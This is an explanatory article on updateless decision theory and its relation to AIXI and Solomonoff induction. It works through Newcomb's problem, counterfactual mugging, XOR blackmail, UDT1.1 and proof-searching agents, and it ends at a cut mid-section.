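# Updateless decision theory and UDT-AIXI, its combination with universal induction

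## Background: decision rules, universal induction and AIXI

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on the web forum LessWrong. An agent that follows UDT adopts the complete plan of action that looked best before it had observed anything, and keeps to that plan even after observing that some of the outcomes it weighed never happened. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent, addresses the different problem of how to act well in a world while knowing only that some computer program could generate it. UDT-AIXI would combine the two, but nobody has yet completed it. Doing so requires explaining how an agent can reason about its own choice as one more fact about the world, and how much weight it should give to outcomes in worlds that turn out not to be its own.

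### Expected utility, updating and policies

In standard decision theory, an agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a prior, which gives each possible world a weight before any observation. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose a walker puts the probability of rain at 0.3. She values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and a soaking at 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes the umbrella.

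The agent uses Bayes' rule to take account of an observation. It multiplies the weight of each world by the probability of the observation in that world, then rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, if dry weather is forecast on 90 percent of the days that turn out dry and 20 percent of those that turn out wet, the weights after a dry forecast are 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for dry and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for rain. Rescaling gives a probability of rain of about 0.09, so leaving the umbrella at home now has a higher expected utility (9.1) than carrying it (8). Updating means replacing the prior with these revised probabilities and using them to choose.

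The walker could also have chosen a policy the night before. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations. With two forecasts and two actions, she has four policies. The best by her prior is to carry the umbrella only after a wet forecast, which has an expected value of 0.31 × 8 + 0.63 × 10 = 8.78. This policy prescribes the same action after each forecast as she would have chosen by updating, because the value of a policy here is a sum with one term per forecast, and her action after each forecast affects only that forecast's term. An updating agent maximizes each term and therefore maximizes the sum.

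The argument fails if something in the world reacts to the policy itself, so that what she would do after one forecast changes what happens after the other. Unlike the weather, a predictor reacts in this way. In this field, "predictor" means anything in the world whose behaviour depends on what the agent does or would do.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Predictors had already divided philosophers before anyone proposed an updateless theory. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the two main positions in a common notation. An agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which has utility u(e). The world also has a hidden state s, which the agent cannot see and which may influence both the action and the percept. Evidential decision theory selects

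a = arg maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a) · u(e)

and causal decision theory selects

a = arg maxₐ Σₑ Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s) · u(e)

Here "arg max" means the action that makes the expression largest, Σ a sum over all percepts or all hidden states, and P(s | a) the probability of s given that the agent does a. The formulas differ in one factor. An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about the hidden state, whereas a causal agent keeps its earlier belief because its action cannot cause the hidden state. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes the causal calculation as cutting every arrow that leads into the action in a diagram of causes, setting the action by hand, and following the effects forward.

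Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates evidential from causal decision theory. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. In Everitt and colleagues' version, the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the predictor errs one time in a hundred, the evidential agent expects 990,000 dollars from one box and 11,000 from both, so it takes one. The causal agent keeps the probability of a full box at one half whichever choice it considers, so it expects 500,000 dollars from one box and 501,000 from both, and takes both. It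 would do so whatever probability it gave to a full box, since the transparent box adds 1,000 dollars in either case. The evidential agent takes one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4 percent favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 21.3 percent favoured taking one. Two-boxers accept that they will usually end up poorer but deny that this makes them irrational, because the money is already in the box or not when they choose. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision rule by how much its followers earn, and one-boxing is better by that measure.

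Their measure does not favour evidential reasoning in every case. In one example, a parasite costs its host 10 units of utility and also makes people fond of cats. Half the population has it, and 80 percent of the infected pet a kitten when offered one, against 20 percent of the healthy. Petting is worth 1. The evidential agent computes −7 for petting and −2 for refraining, so it leaves the kitten alone. Petting does not affect whether the agent is infected, so it gives up a harmless pleasure only to avoid bad news. The causal agent computes −4 and −5 and pets the kitten. The evidential formula also has a technical weakness, because P(s | a) is undefined if the agent is certain that it will not do a. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to require that the agent give every action a nonzero probability.

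Causal reasoning also does badly when an agent faces its own copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic programs that must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal agent treats the probability p that the other cooperates as fixed, computes 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. Its copy does the same, so each gets 1 instead of 2. Neither program causally affects the other, but identical deterministic programs must give the same output on the same input, and the causal formula does not include this logical constraint. Many decision theorists still defend defection. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who could rewrite one copy after the copying should make it defect, but they deny that an agent that is itself one of the copies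 is in that position.

### Counterfactual mugging and dynamic inconsistency

An evidential agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which both evidential and causal agents refuse a deal they would have welcomed before the coin toss it depends on. A perfectly honest predictor, usually called Omega, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks for 100 dollars. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the 100 on tails. Nothing else depends on the agent's answer, and the two will never meet again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin would land tails in practically every branch of a many-worlds universe, so the agent cannot count on a copy of itself receiving the 10,000 in another branch.

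Before the toss, the agent approves of the deal because an even chance of gaining 10,000 dollars outweighs an even chance of losing 100. After the coin lands tails, the agent updates and assigns heads probability zero. The possible gain no longer affects its expected utility, so it compares losing 100 dollars with losing nothing and refuses to pay. An agent that reasons evidentially also refuses. Paying is still strong evidence that Omega would have paid out on heads, but the agent now gives heads no weight. It refuses even though it had already taken the possibility of tails into account when it approved of the deal.

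This reversal is an instance of dynamic inconsistency: the agent would, if it could, commit in advance to a different action from the one it will later choose. Such an agent will pay to commit itself, as in a variant of Newcomb's problem by Everitt and colleagues where it can buy a contract for $300,000 that fines it $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. A causal agent buys the contract if it is offered before the prediction, and finishes with $700,000. An agent that takes one box without the contract expects $990,000.

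Evidential agents have a similar defect. An evidential agent that can look into the opaque box before choosing prefers not to, because it knows it would take both boxes after seeing the contents. Under its prior, the policy of looking and still taking one box is worth 990,000 dollars, the same as taking one box without looking. But after seeing a full box, it would compare 1,000,000 dollars with 1,001,000 and take both, so it stays consistent only by predicting this and choosing not to look.

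Nesov rules out a contract to pay, because the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. If anything makes the agent pay, it must be the way it reasons. His post leaves open whether it should pay. One commenter countered with an opposite predictor, which gives 10,000 dollars to those who would have refused Omega. An agent whose prior made that predictor much more likely than Omega would do better to refuse, so the case for paying depends on the prior as well as the decision rule.

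### Solomonoff's universal prior

Bayes' rule fixes how weights change and leaves their starting values open. Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to set them in 1964, which Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presents as an exact form of Occam's razor. Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its program. The universal prior ξ(x) of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Coin flips spell out a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), and so

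ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output on U begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each further bit halves a program's weight. How long a program is depends on the machine U, so the weights depend on it too.

A toy version with three programs shows how the prior learns.

| Program | Length in bits | Output | Weight | Share at the start | Share after "01" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
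| A | 3 | 0000… | 1/8 | 8/11 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0101… | 1/32 | 2/11 | 2/3 |
| C | 6 | 0110… | 1/64 | 1/11 | 1/3 |

All three programs output 0 as the first symbol, so observing it doesn't change their weights. The second symbol, 1, rules out A, even though A began with most of the weight. B and C both output the observed symbols, so their weights stay in the two-to-one ratio set by their lengths. Only B outputs 0 next, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 2/3.

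The real sum runs over infinitely many programs. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that if a computable probability distribution μ generates a binary sequence, the expected total squared error of the universal prior's predictions is at most ½ ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 347 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs.

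### AIXI's rule of action

A predictor only watches. Hutter turned Solomonoff's predictor into an agent by letting the programs respond to actions. In each cycle i the agent emits an action aᵢ and receives a percept, which consists of an observation oᵢ and a numerical reward rᵢ. An environment is a program q that reads actions and returns percepts, and its prior weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)). AIXI's rule, in the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, but split here into two lines, is

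aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The present cycle is k, and the last cycle of the agent's life is m. The brackets after each "max" and Σ show what it ranges over, and the dots between them stand for the cycles from k + 1 to m − 1. The square bracket contains the total reward from cycle k to cycle m. W is the combined weight of all the environments that would produce exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ in response to the actions a₁ to aₘ. Evaluating the formula from right to left means choosing the best last action for every history that could lead up to it, averaging over the percepts that could come before it, choosing the best action before those, and so on back to the present. Percepts from cycles before k have already occurred, so a program adds to W only if it reproduces all of them. Programs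 that do not are eliminated, as in the table, and in this sense AIXI is an updating agent.

Let A, B and C now be environments that show the symbols in the table whatever the agent does, and let the agent have one choice left after "01". B gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. C gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The expected reward is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 for left and 1/3 × 3 = 1 for right, so AIXI goes right. AIXI loses nothing by ignoring A here, because A never shows "01" and so the agent's choice after "01" cannot affect its rewards in A. Hutter notes that, in general, an agent with a fixed lifetime behaves the same whether it chooses step by step using the updated weights or chooses the policy with the highest expected reward at the outset. Within the class of environments that AIXI considers, an updateless agent therefore cannot improve on AIXI's choices, just as it could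 not improve on the walker's decision about her umbrella.

No computer could run AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not even limit computable, which means that no program can output a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's actions. Exact ties are one obstacle, because it is hard to establish that two actions are equally good, even though either would do. An agent that only has to come within a small margin of the best value is limit computable. Hutter also constructed a version that considers only programs of up to l bits and t steps of running time, but its computation time grows as t · 2^l.

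AIXI cannot be run, so it serves as a theoretical standard. Hutter shows that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. He also expects, without a full proof, that no agent learns substantially faster across all environments. Soares and Fallenstein argue that procedures nobody can run are worth studying because someone who cannot define the best decision even in theory is poorly placed to design ways of approximating it.

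### The boundary between AIXI and its world

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has work tapes that the other cannot reach. The environment can respond to the agent's actions but has no access to how the agent chooses them. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and compare them to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) add that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy.

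This interface cannot represent counterfactual mugging. In the formula, a percept can depend only on the program q and the actions taken so far. Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, and that action is not part of a history in which the coin landed heads. A program can contain a fixed guess that the agent would pay, but the guess is the same for every policy AIXI considers, so AIXI gives a policy of paying no credit for Omega's payment.

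AIXI can model Newcomb's problem more easily when the box is closed. The agent learns the contents only after choosing, so a program can return a million after one-boxing and a thousand after two-boxing, and over many rounds AIXI could come to favour one-boxing. This does not work if the agent sees the contents before it chooses, because the percept would have to depend on a later action.

Exact predictors of AIXI also raise a computability problem. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, but AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no hypothesis in the sum matches a world that contains a second AIXI or a perfect simulation of the first. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about agents that meet others like themselves. The guarantees AIXI inherits from Solomonoff induction assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses, so they do not apply in such a world. A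 universal agent for worlds with predictors would need hypotheses that can take its policy as an input, and it would have to be no harder to compute than the worlds it reasons about.

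## 2009–2010: the first two versions of updateless decision theory

AIXI's environments receive the agent's actions and nothing else. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent whose hypotheses are programs that may run the agent's own decision algorithm, so a hypothesis can contain a predictor that examines the agent. Dai combined ideas from discussions on LessWrong with his own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, had by then mentioned a "timeless decision theory" but not published it. The 2009 design became known as UDT1 after Dai corrected it in 2010.

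### The decision as the output of a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output string Y. A deterministic program S returns the same output for a given X, wherever and however often it runs. Dai therefore asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other string Z.

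Every program that calls S as a subroutine on X would then receive Y, which might change the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y. Y can also have logical consequences, which are effects on programs that never call S. Such a program may use a routine S′ that has different code but always gives the same output as S, or a routine that returns only the first bit of S's output. The output of S mathematically determines the output of either routine, and so also affects how the program runs. A predictor that works out what S would do is a routine of this kind. Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with the agent's decision running somewhere inside it.

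This settles the case of the two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Both actions are the output of one algorithm on one input, so the agent compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Soares and Fallenstein identify two insights behind UDT. One is to treat an action as a logical output, an idea they credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with reaching independently. The other is that an agent should choose among policies before it updates. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued for this in 1994, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had applied it to an infinite decision problem in 2004.

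Dai's algorithm contains the following parts:

- a list of world programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, which stand for the universes the agent cares about;
- a utility function U, which assigns a number to each sequence E = ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where Eᵢ is the execution history of Pᵢ, the full record of how it runs;
- a "mathematical intuition" M, which estimates how the programs would run for each output that S might return.

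McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes M(X, Y, E) for the probability that the programs would have the execution histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities sum to one. The expected utility of Y is

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and UDT1 returns the output Y* for which this is largest. Neither Dai nor McAllister explains how M arrives at its numbers. McAllister believes that Dai lets M read the source code of the world programs, but points out that the formula needs only the probabilities.

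A program with a fixed input can run in only one way, so the probabilities in M express what the agent has not yet worked out about mathematics. Uncertainty about which program is the real universe enters through U instead. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, U takes the form

U(E) = w₁ · u₁(E₁) + w₂ · u₂(E₂) + …

where uᵢ values the history of a single program and the weights wᵢ form the agent's prior. U can also express preferences that do not split up in this way, such as a wish that exactly one of two universes should contain a certain poem.

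The weights never change. When S receives X, it may find that some programs never call it with X and do not otherwise depend on its output. Those programs add the same amount to the expected utility of every Y, so S can leave them out of the comparison without setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest.

### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai writes Nesov's game as a single program P that takes the result of the coin toss as its input. He swaps the sides of the coin, so Omega asks for 100 dollars on heads and pays 10,000 on tails.

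The agent starts with a balance of 100 dollars. If the input is heads, P calls S on "heads" and deducts 100 dollars if S returns the instruction to give the money. If the input is tails, P runs a routine that predicts what S would return on "heads", and adds 10,000 dollars if the predicted output is to give the money. Each run has a weight of one half, and utility equals the final balance. With a perfect predictor, the results are as follows.

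| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 100 dollars | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| Refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

UDT1 therefore gives the money. An agent that updated on heads would delete the tails column, compare 0 with 100, and refuse. UDT1 uses the observation only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. The prediction in the tails run depends on what S would return on "heads", so S must include that run in its calculation even though the run never calls S on "heads".

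Suppose now that the predictor is right with probability q, whether the agent gives or refuses. Giving is worth

½ · 0 + ½ · (100 + 10,000q) = 50 + 5,000q

and refusing is worth

½ · 100 + ½ · (100 + 10,000(1 − q)) = 5,100 − 5,000q.

Giving is better if 10,000q exceeds 5,050, that is, if q exceeds 0.505. The predictor therefore need only be slightly better than a coin flip. The choice depends on how much giving raises the chance of a favourable prediction. Giving costs 100 dollars on heads and brings an expected 10,000 dollars times that increase on tails, so an increase of more than one percentage point is enough. It would be worth giving to a predictor that paid 60 percent of givers and 58 percent of refusers, but not to one that paid everybody. In Dai's design, the agent looks inside the prediction routine, and M estimates how strongly the prediction depends on S.

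Other forum members soon restated the argument without referring to programs. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) describes the agent as all of its copies at once. The agent's decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, which have equal weight, and learning which one it is in does not change the weights.

*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the pseudonymous forum member AlephNeil, replaces Omega's prediction in the game with a decision by the agent itself. The agent is asked the same question whether the coin lands heads or tails, and cannot tell which occurred. Answering yes costs 100 dollars after heads and brings 10,000 after tails, so the game becomes an ordinary bet at good odds. AlephNeil holds that the two games are equivalent for anyone who accepts certain philosophical views, including that a person does not differ in principle from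 a functionally identical automaton and that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel universes. Nesov had ruled out the appeal to parallel universes by stipulating that the coin lands the same way in practically every branch. The modified game shows which policy is better by the prior, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that an outcome that never happened should no longer count. Later critics developed this objection.

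### When the rule agrees with updating

UDT1 keeps what Bayesian reasoning gets right, as Dai shows with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability p that the ball will be red. It scores log₂ p if the ball is red and log₂(1 − p) if it is white, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. The world program takes a number that encodes the order of the draws, calls S before each draw with the list of balls drawn so far, and adds up the scores. All orders have equal weight.

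Consider the output p that S returns on the list "red". Half of the orders begin with a red ball, and in four ninths of those the next ball is red as well. The output therefore contributes

½ · [4/9 · log₂ p + 5/9 · log₂(1 − p)]

to the average score, and this is largest at p = 4/9. Orders that begin with white never call S on "red", so p makes no difference to them. An updating agent would discard those orders, rescale the remaining weights, and maximize the square bracket without the factor of one half, which also gives 4/9.

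The same reasoning applied to every other list gives the rule that p equals the number of red balls left divided by the total number of balls left. In Dai's sample run, the predictions begin 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, and the final score is about −7.98. The score is the same for every order of draws, because the probabilities the agent gives to the colours that appear always multiply to 1/252, where 252 is the number of possible colour sequences. Answering one half every time would score −10. The updateless agent learns from the draws because the policy that looks best in advance is one that responds to them.

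The urn is an instance of a general condition. Let P(w) be the prior weight of a world w, and U(w, π) the utility that results there if the agent follows policy π. The value of the policy by the prior is

V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π).

Take a history h, meaning everything the agent has observed and done up to some moment, and separate the worlds in which h occurs from those in which it does not. If P(h) is the total weight of the worlds where h occurs, then

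V(π) = P(h) · E[U | h, π] + Σ P(w) · U(w, π), with the sum over worlds where h does not occur.

E[U | h, π] is the expected utility after updating on h. Assume that no world depends on what the agent does at histories that do not occur in that world. Then changing the action at h does not affect any world where h does not occur, so h still does not occur there. Changing the action also cannot remove h from a world where it occurred. If it did, that world would no longer depend on the action at h, so changing the action back could not restore h. This contradicts the fact that h occurred under the original action.

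So the division of worlds stays fixed, and only the first term depends on the action at h. The factor P(h) is positive, so it does not affect which action is best. If the policy with the highest V took an action at h that was worse by the updated probabilities, swapping in the better action would raise V, which is a contradiction. The same argument covers a change to the whole plan from h onwards, because later histories can occur only where h has occurred. Apart from ties, the best policy by the prior therefore agrees with updating at every history of positive probability. At a history of probability zero, the first term is zero, so the prior does not constrain the action.

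The walker with her umbrella satisfies the condition, and so does AIXI, whose percepts depend only on actions already taken. AlephNeil states a similar result for game trees. If every branching point belongs either to the player or to chance, and the player forgets nothing, the player can update at each point and find the best strategy by working backwards from the end. This method fails when the tree contains "telepathic robots", AlephNeil's term for robots whose behaviour depends on the player's strategy whether or not the player has carried it out.

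Economists rely on the same equivalence when they treat a series of choices as one choice made in advance. The economists Hanany and Klibanoff point out that under expected utility, Bayesian updating implies dynamic consistency, which they call the primary justification for updating. That justification no longer holds when a predictor reads the agent's policy. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that updates, because updating on everything is itself a policy. The policy chooser therefore never does worse, measured by the prior, and the updating agent cannot always imitate it.

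The condition concerns only updating. In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, the agent observes nothing about the contents before choosing, so updating makes no difference. UDT1 takes one box there because M connects the prediction with the output of S.

### Rides, letters and threats

The condition also fails when a policy affects which observations the agent will make. In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he foresees that she will pay him on arrival. AlephNeil assigns 0 to staying in the desert and 10 to reaching town, and subtracts 1 for paying, so the policy of paying is worth 9 and the policy of refusing is worth 0. Once in town, an updating traveller would compare 9 with 10 and keep her money. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind. Whether he rescues her depends on what she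 would do in town, a history that does not occur if she is left in the desert.

UDT1 pays both the driver and Omega, but it does not pay every predictor that asks. In XOR blackmail, an honest predictor sends the owner of a building a letter if exactly one of two statements is true: the building has termites, or the owner will pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".) Suppose the letter asks for 100 dollars, and termites are present with probability 0.01 and cost 10,000 dollars to remove.

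| World | Prior | Owner would pay | Owner would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No termites | 0.99 | Letter arrives, loses 100 | No letter, loses 0 |
| Termites | 0.01 | No letter, loses 10,000 | Letter arrives, loses 10,000 |
| Expected loss | | 199 | 100 |

Refusing is the better policy, and UDT1 refuses. A policy of paying doesn't make termites less likely. It only means that the letter arrives when the building is sound instead of when it is infested. An evidential agent that has received the letter reasons that its building must be sound if it pays and infested if it refuses, so it pays. In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky observes that the predictor can therefore collect money from every evidential agent whose building has no termites. Owners who refuse get the letter only if they do have termites, so for them it is a free warning.

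A causal agent refuses too, since paying cannot remove termites. An evidential agent that compared whole policies by its prior would also weigh the 199 against the 100 and refuse. The usual evidential agent pays because it updates on the letter before it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein describe an earlier version with larger stakes, in which a company scandal with a probability of 0.4 percent would cost an investor 150 million dollars and the letter demands 100 million. The expected loss is 100.2 million dollars for a policy of paying and 0.6 million for a policy of refusing.

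Causal agents are vulnerable to real threats. In another case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and the agent at least 150 million dollars unless the agent pays 100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a causal agent pays because it would rather lose 100 million than 150 million, and the researcher attacks because the agent is willing to pay. An agent that compares policies using its prior finds that if its policy is to refuse, the researcher won't release the virus and it will lose nothing.

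A causal agent could avoid that attack by choosing whole policies, but Soares and Fallenstein change the case so that this is not enough. The researcher now makes the prediction from an old copy of the agent's source code, and the agent may modify itself afterwards. A causal agent believes it cannot influence the old copy, so it sees no benefit in committing to refuse. If it were certain that the copy would stay unmodified, it would even pay 49 million dollars to avoid such a commitment, because 49 million plus 100 million is less than 150 million. UDT treats the researcher's calculation as another run of its own algorithm, so its decision to refuse also determines the prediction. This case requires both of the insights that Soares and Fallenstein attribute to UDT.

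UDT's treatment of mere correlations is less secure. In the Smoking Lesion, which resembles the problem of the parasite that makes people fond of cats, a lesion inclines people to smoke. AlephNeil argues that UDT advises smoking, because the decision-maker has full control over the code of S and the lesion cannot have written part of it in advance. One commenter replied that reframing the problem to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The objection has some force, since Dai's formula alone does not imply that one should smoke. If M used the ordinary statistics on smokers and lesions as its probabilities, UDT1 would behave like an evidential agent and abstain. UDT1 advises smoking only if M's probabilities reflect the fact that S's output does not determine who has the lesion.

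### Two copies and UDT1.1

In each of these problems with a predictor, only one observation matters, so choosing the best output for it amounts to choosing the best policy. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best policy in general, because UDT1 takes logical connections between its outputs into account, but in February 2010 he published a counterexample.

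Omega tells an agent that it has just been copied and that the copies are numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and chooses option A or B without communicating. Each receives 10 dollars if they choose differently and nothing otherwise. Copy 1 has to estimate what S(2) would be if S(1) were A. If M infers that S(2) would also be A, then by symmetry S(1) = B would go with S(2) = B, so both options appear to be worth nothing. If M instead infers that S(2) would be B, then by symmetry S(1) = B would go with S(2) = A, so both options appear to be worth 10 dollars and copy 1 may as well take A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both receive nothing.

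Neither assumption about the logical connection gives UDT1 a reason to choose differently on 1 and on 2. UDT1 can fail in a related way even without a tie. Suppose the copies receive 10 dollars each if both choose B, 1 dollar each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If M holds the other copy's output fixed at A, then A is the best reply for each copy, although the policy of choosing B on both inputs would earn them ten times as much.

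Dai's remedy was UDT1.1, which puts the input aside and evaluates complete policies. In McAllister's notation, I is the set of input-output mappings that the algorithm might implement. A mapping f in I assigns an output to every input, so it is a policy. The mathematical intuition now estimates M(f, E), the probability that the world programs would have the execution histories E if the algorithm implemented f. UDT1.1 computes

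EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

for every f in I, selects the mapping f* with the highest value, and only then looks at its input X and returns f*(X). The calculation does not involve X, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat it. With two inputs and two options, the copies have four policies to compare.

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | 0 |
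| f₂ | B | B | 0 |
| f₃ | A | B | 10 |
| f₄ | B | A | 10 |

The last two policies tie. Both copies run the same calculation before they use their numbers, so they break the tie in the same way. If the algorithm selects f₃, copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and each receives 10 dollars. If each copy flipped a fair coin instead, they would choose differently only half the time, and each would receive 5 dollars on average.

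A commenter on the later post *CDT=EDT=UDT* judged that UDT1 can probably still coordinate in some cases where copies make different observations, but that at least some such cases seem to require UDT1.1. UDT1.1 requires a lot of computation, because k possible outputs and n possible inputs give kⁿ policies. Thirty inputs with two possible outputs each already give more than a billion policies. Later work on agents with limited computing power tries to reduce this computation.

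Dai also became less hopeful that agents with different source code and different goals might reach a fair outcome by each pursuing its own preferences while taking logical connections into account. He thought that if those connections cannot guarantee a good result even among copies with the same goals, they may well be too weak for agents that differ in both code and goals. UDT1.1 solves the coordination problem only for agents that run the same algorithm with the same preferences.

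### Preferences over programs and logical uncertainty

Dai named two major open problems in his 2009 post, and both also apply to UDT1.1. One is how to translate preferences into world programs. People care about things like friends and health, whereas U assigns values to the execution histories of programs. The agent's decisions serve its designers only if someone faithfully translates their wishes into these values, and Dai did not know how to do this.

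Dai made the task harder by recommending a very wide set of worlds as the default. The cosmologist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure also exists physically. Dai thought a general decision theory could not rule this out, so the agent would need preferences over all of mathematics, perhaps expressed as a utility function over combinations of sentences in set theory. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a later critique, doubts that any agent with practical limits could form such preferences. It also reports that updateless decision theorists disagree about how far back in time the prior should lie.

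The other open problem is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as the output of a long computation. Ordinary probability theory gives every theorem a probability of one, so it cannot guide an agent that has not found the proof. Dai left this problem to M. He also called using expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder until someone solved the problem.

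M must estimate the results of long calculations and also how the world would run if S returned each possible output on X. S is deterministic and will return only one output on X, so for every other output M has to reason from a mathematical falsehood. From 2010 researchers tried to replace M with formal proofs about what follows from each output, but Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory account of such logical counterfactuals yet existed.

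## 2010–2015: deducing the consequences of one's own choice

Dai left it to the mathematical intuition to assess logical counterfactuals (also called counterpossibles), which are claims about what would happen if a program returned an output other than its actual one. Demski and Garrabrant argue that these claims are hard to assess because the agent is part of the world. It therefore cannot act on the world from outside, and it is unclear what it means for a part of the world to "choose".

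In classical logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if a program returns 1, the statement "if it returns 2, the utility is u" is true for every u, and an agent that compared its options by looking for true conditionals could justify any choice. Yet people do seem able to reason from impossible assumptions. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) give the example that encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. This claim would still seem reasonable if someone proved that P ≠ NP, but in classical logic it would then be equally true that encryption would not fail if P = NP.

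From 2010, Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov tried to get around this by asking which conditionals the agent can prove. A conditional may be true even if the agent cannot find a proof of it.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, describes a world program, world(), that takes no input and returns a utility. world() calls another program, agent(), which returns a number representing an action. The agent can read the source code of both. Since world() has no input, its output is a fixed number. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) argues that the agent can still control such a program. The agent has to work out how the output depends on its action, because world() has no parameter for the action.

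Newcomb's problem becomes the following program, where 1 means taking only the opaque box and 2 means taking both.

```
world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

The agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It collects theorems of the form

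agent() = a → world() = u,

where the arrow means "if … then", and returns the action a that goes with the highest u.

If agent() = 2, the second line of the program puts nothing in the opaque box, and the third returns 0 + 1,000. If agent() = 1, the second line puts in a million, and the third returns 1,000,000 + 0. The agent can prove both of these theorems in a few steps, and it therefore takes one box. Neither proof depends on the code of agent(). Assuming a value for agent() fixes both the prediction in the second line and the action in the third, because both lines call agent().

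The agent must not also find a theorem such as agent() = 1 → world() = 0. Combined with the intended theorem for action 1, this would prove agent() ≠ 1, and a few more steps would prove that action 1 leads to a utility of a billion, or any other number. The agent would then pick an action because of such an inflated number and return something PA had proved it does not return, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if PA proves only truths and the length limit leaves room for the extra steps, the agent finds only the two intended theorems. The theorem about taking both boxes has a false antecedent. PA can prove agent() ≠ 2 by tracing the agent's whole calculation, but that proof is too long for the search to reach.

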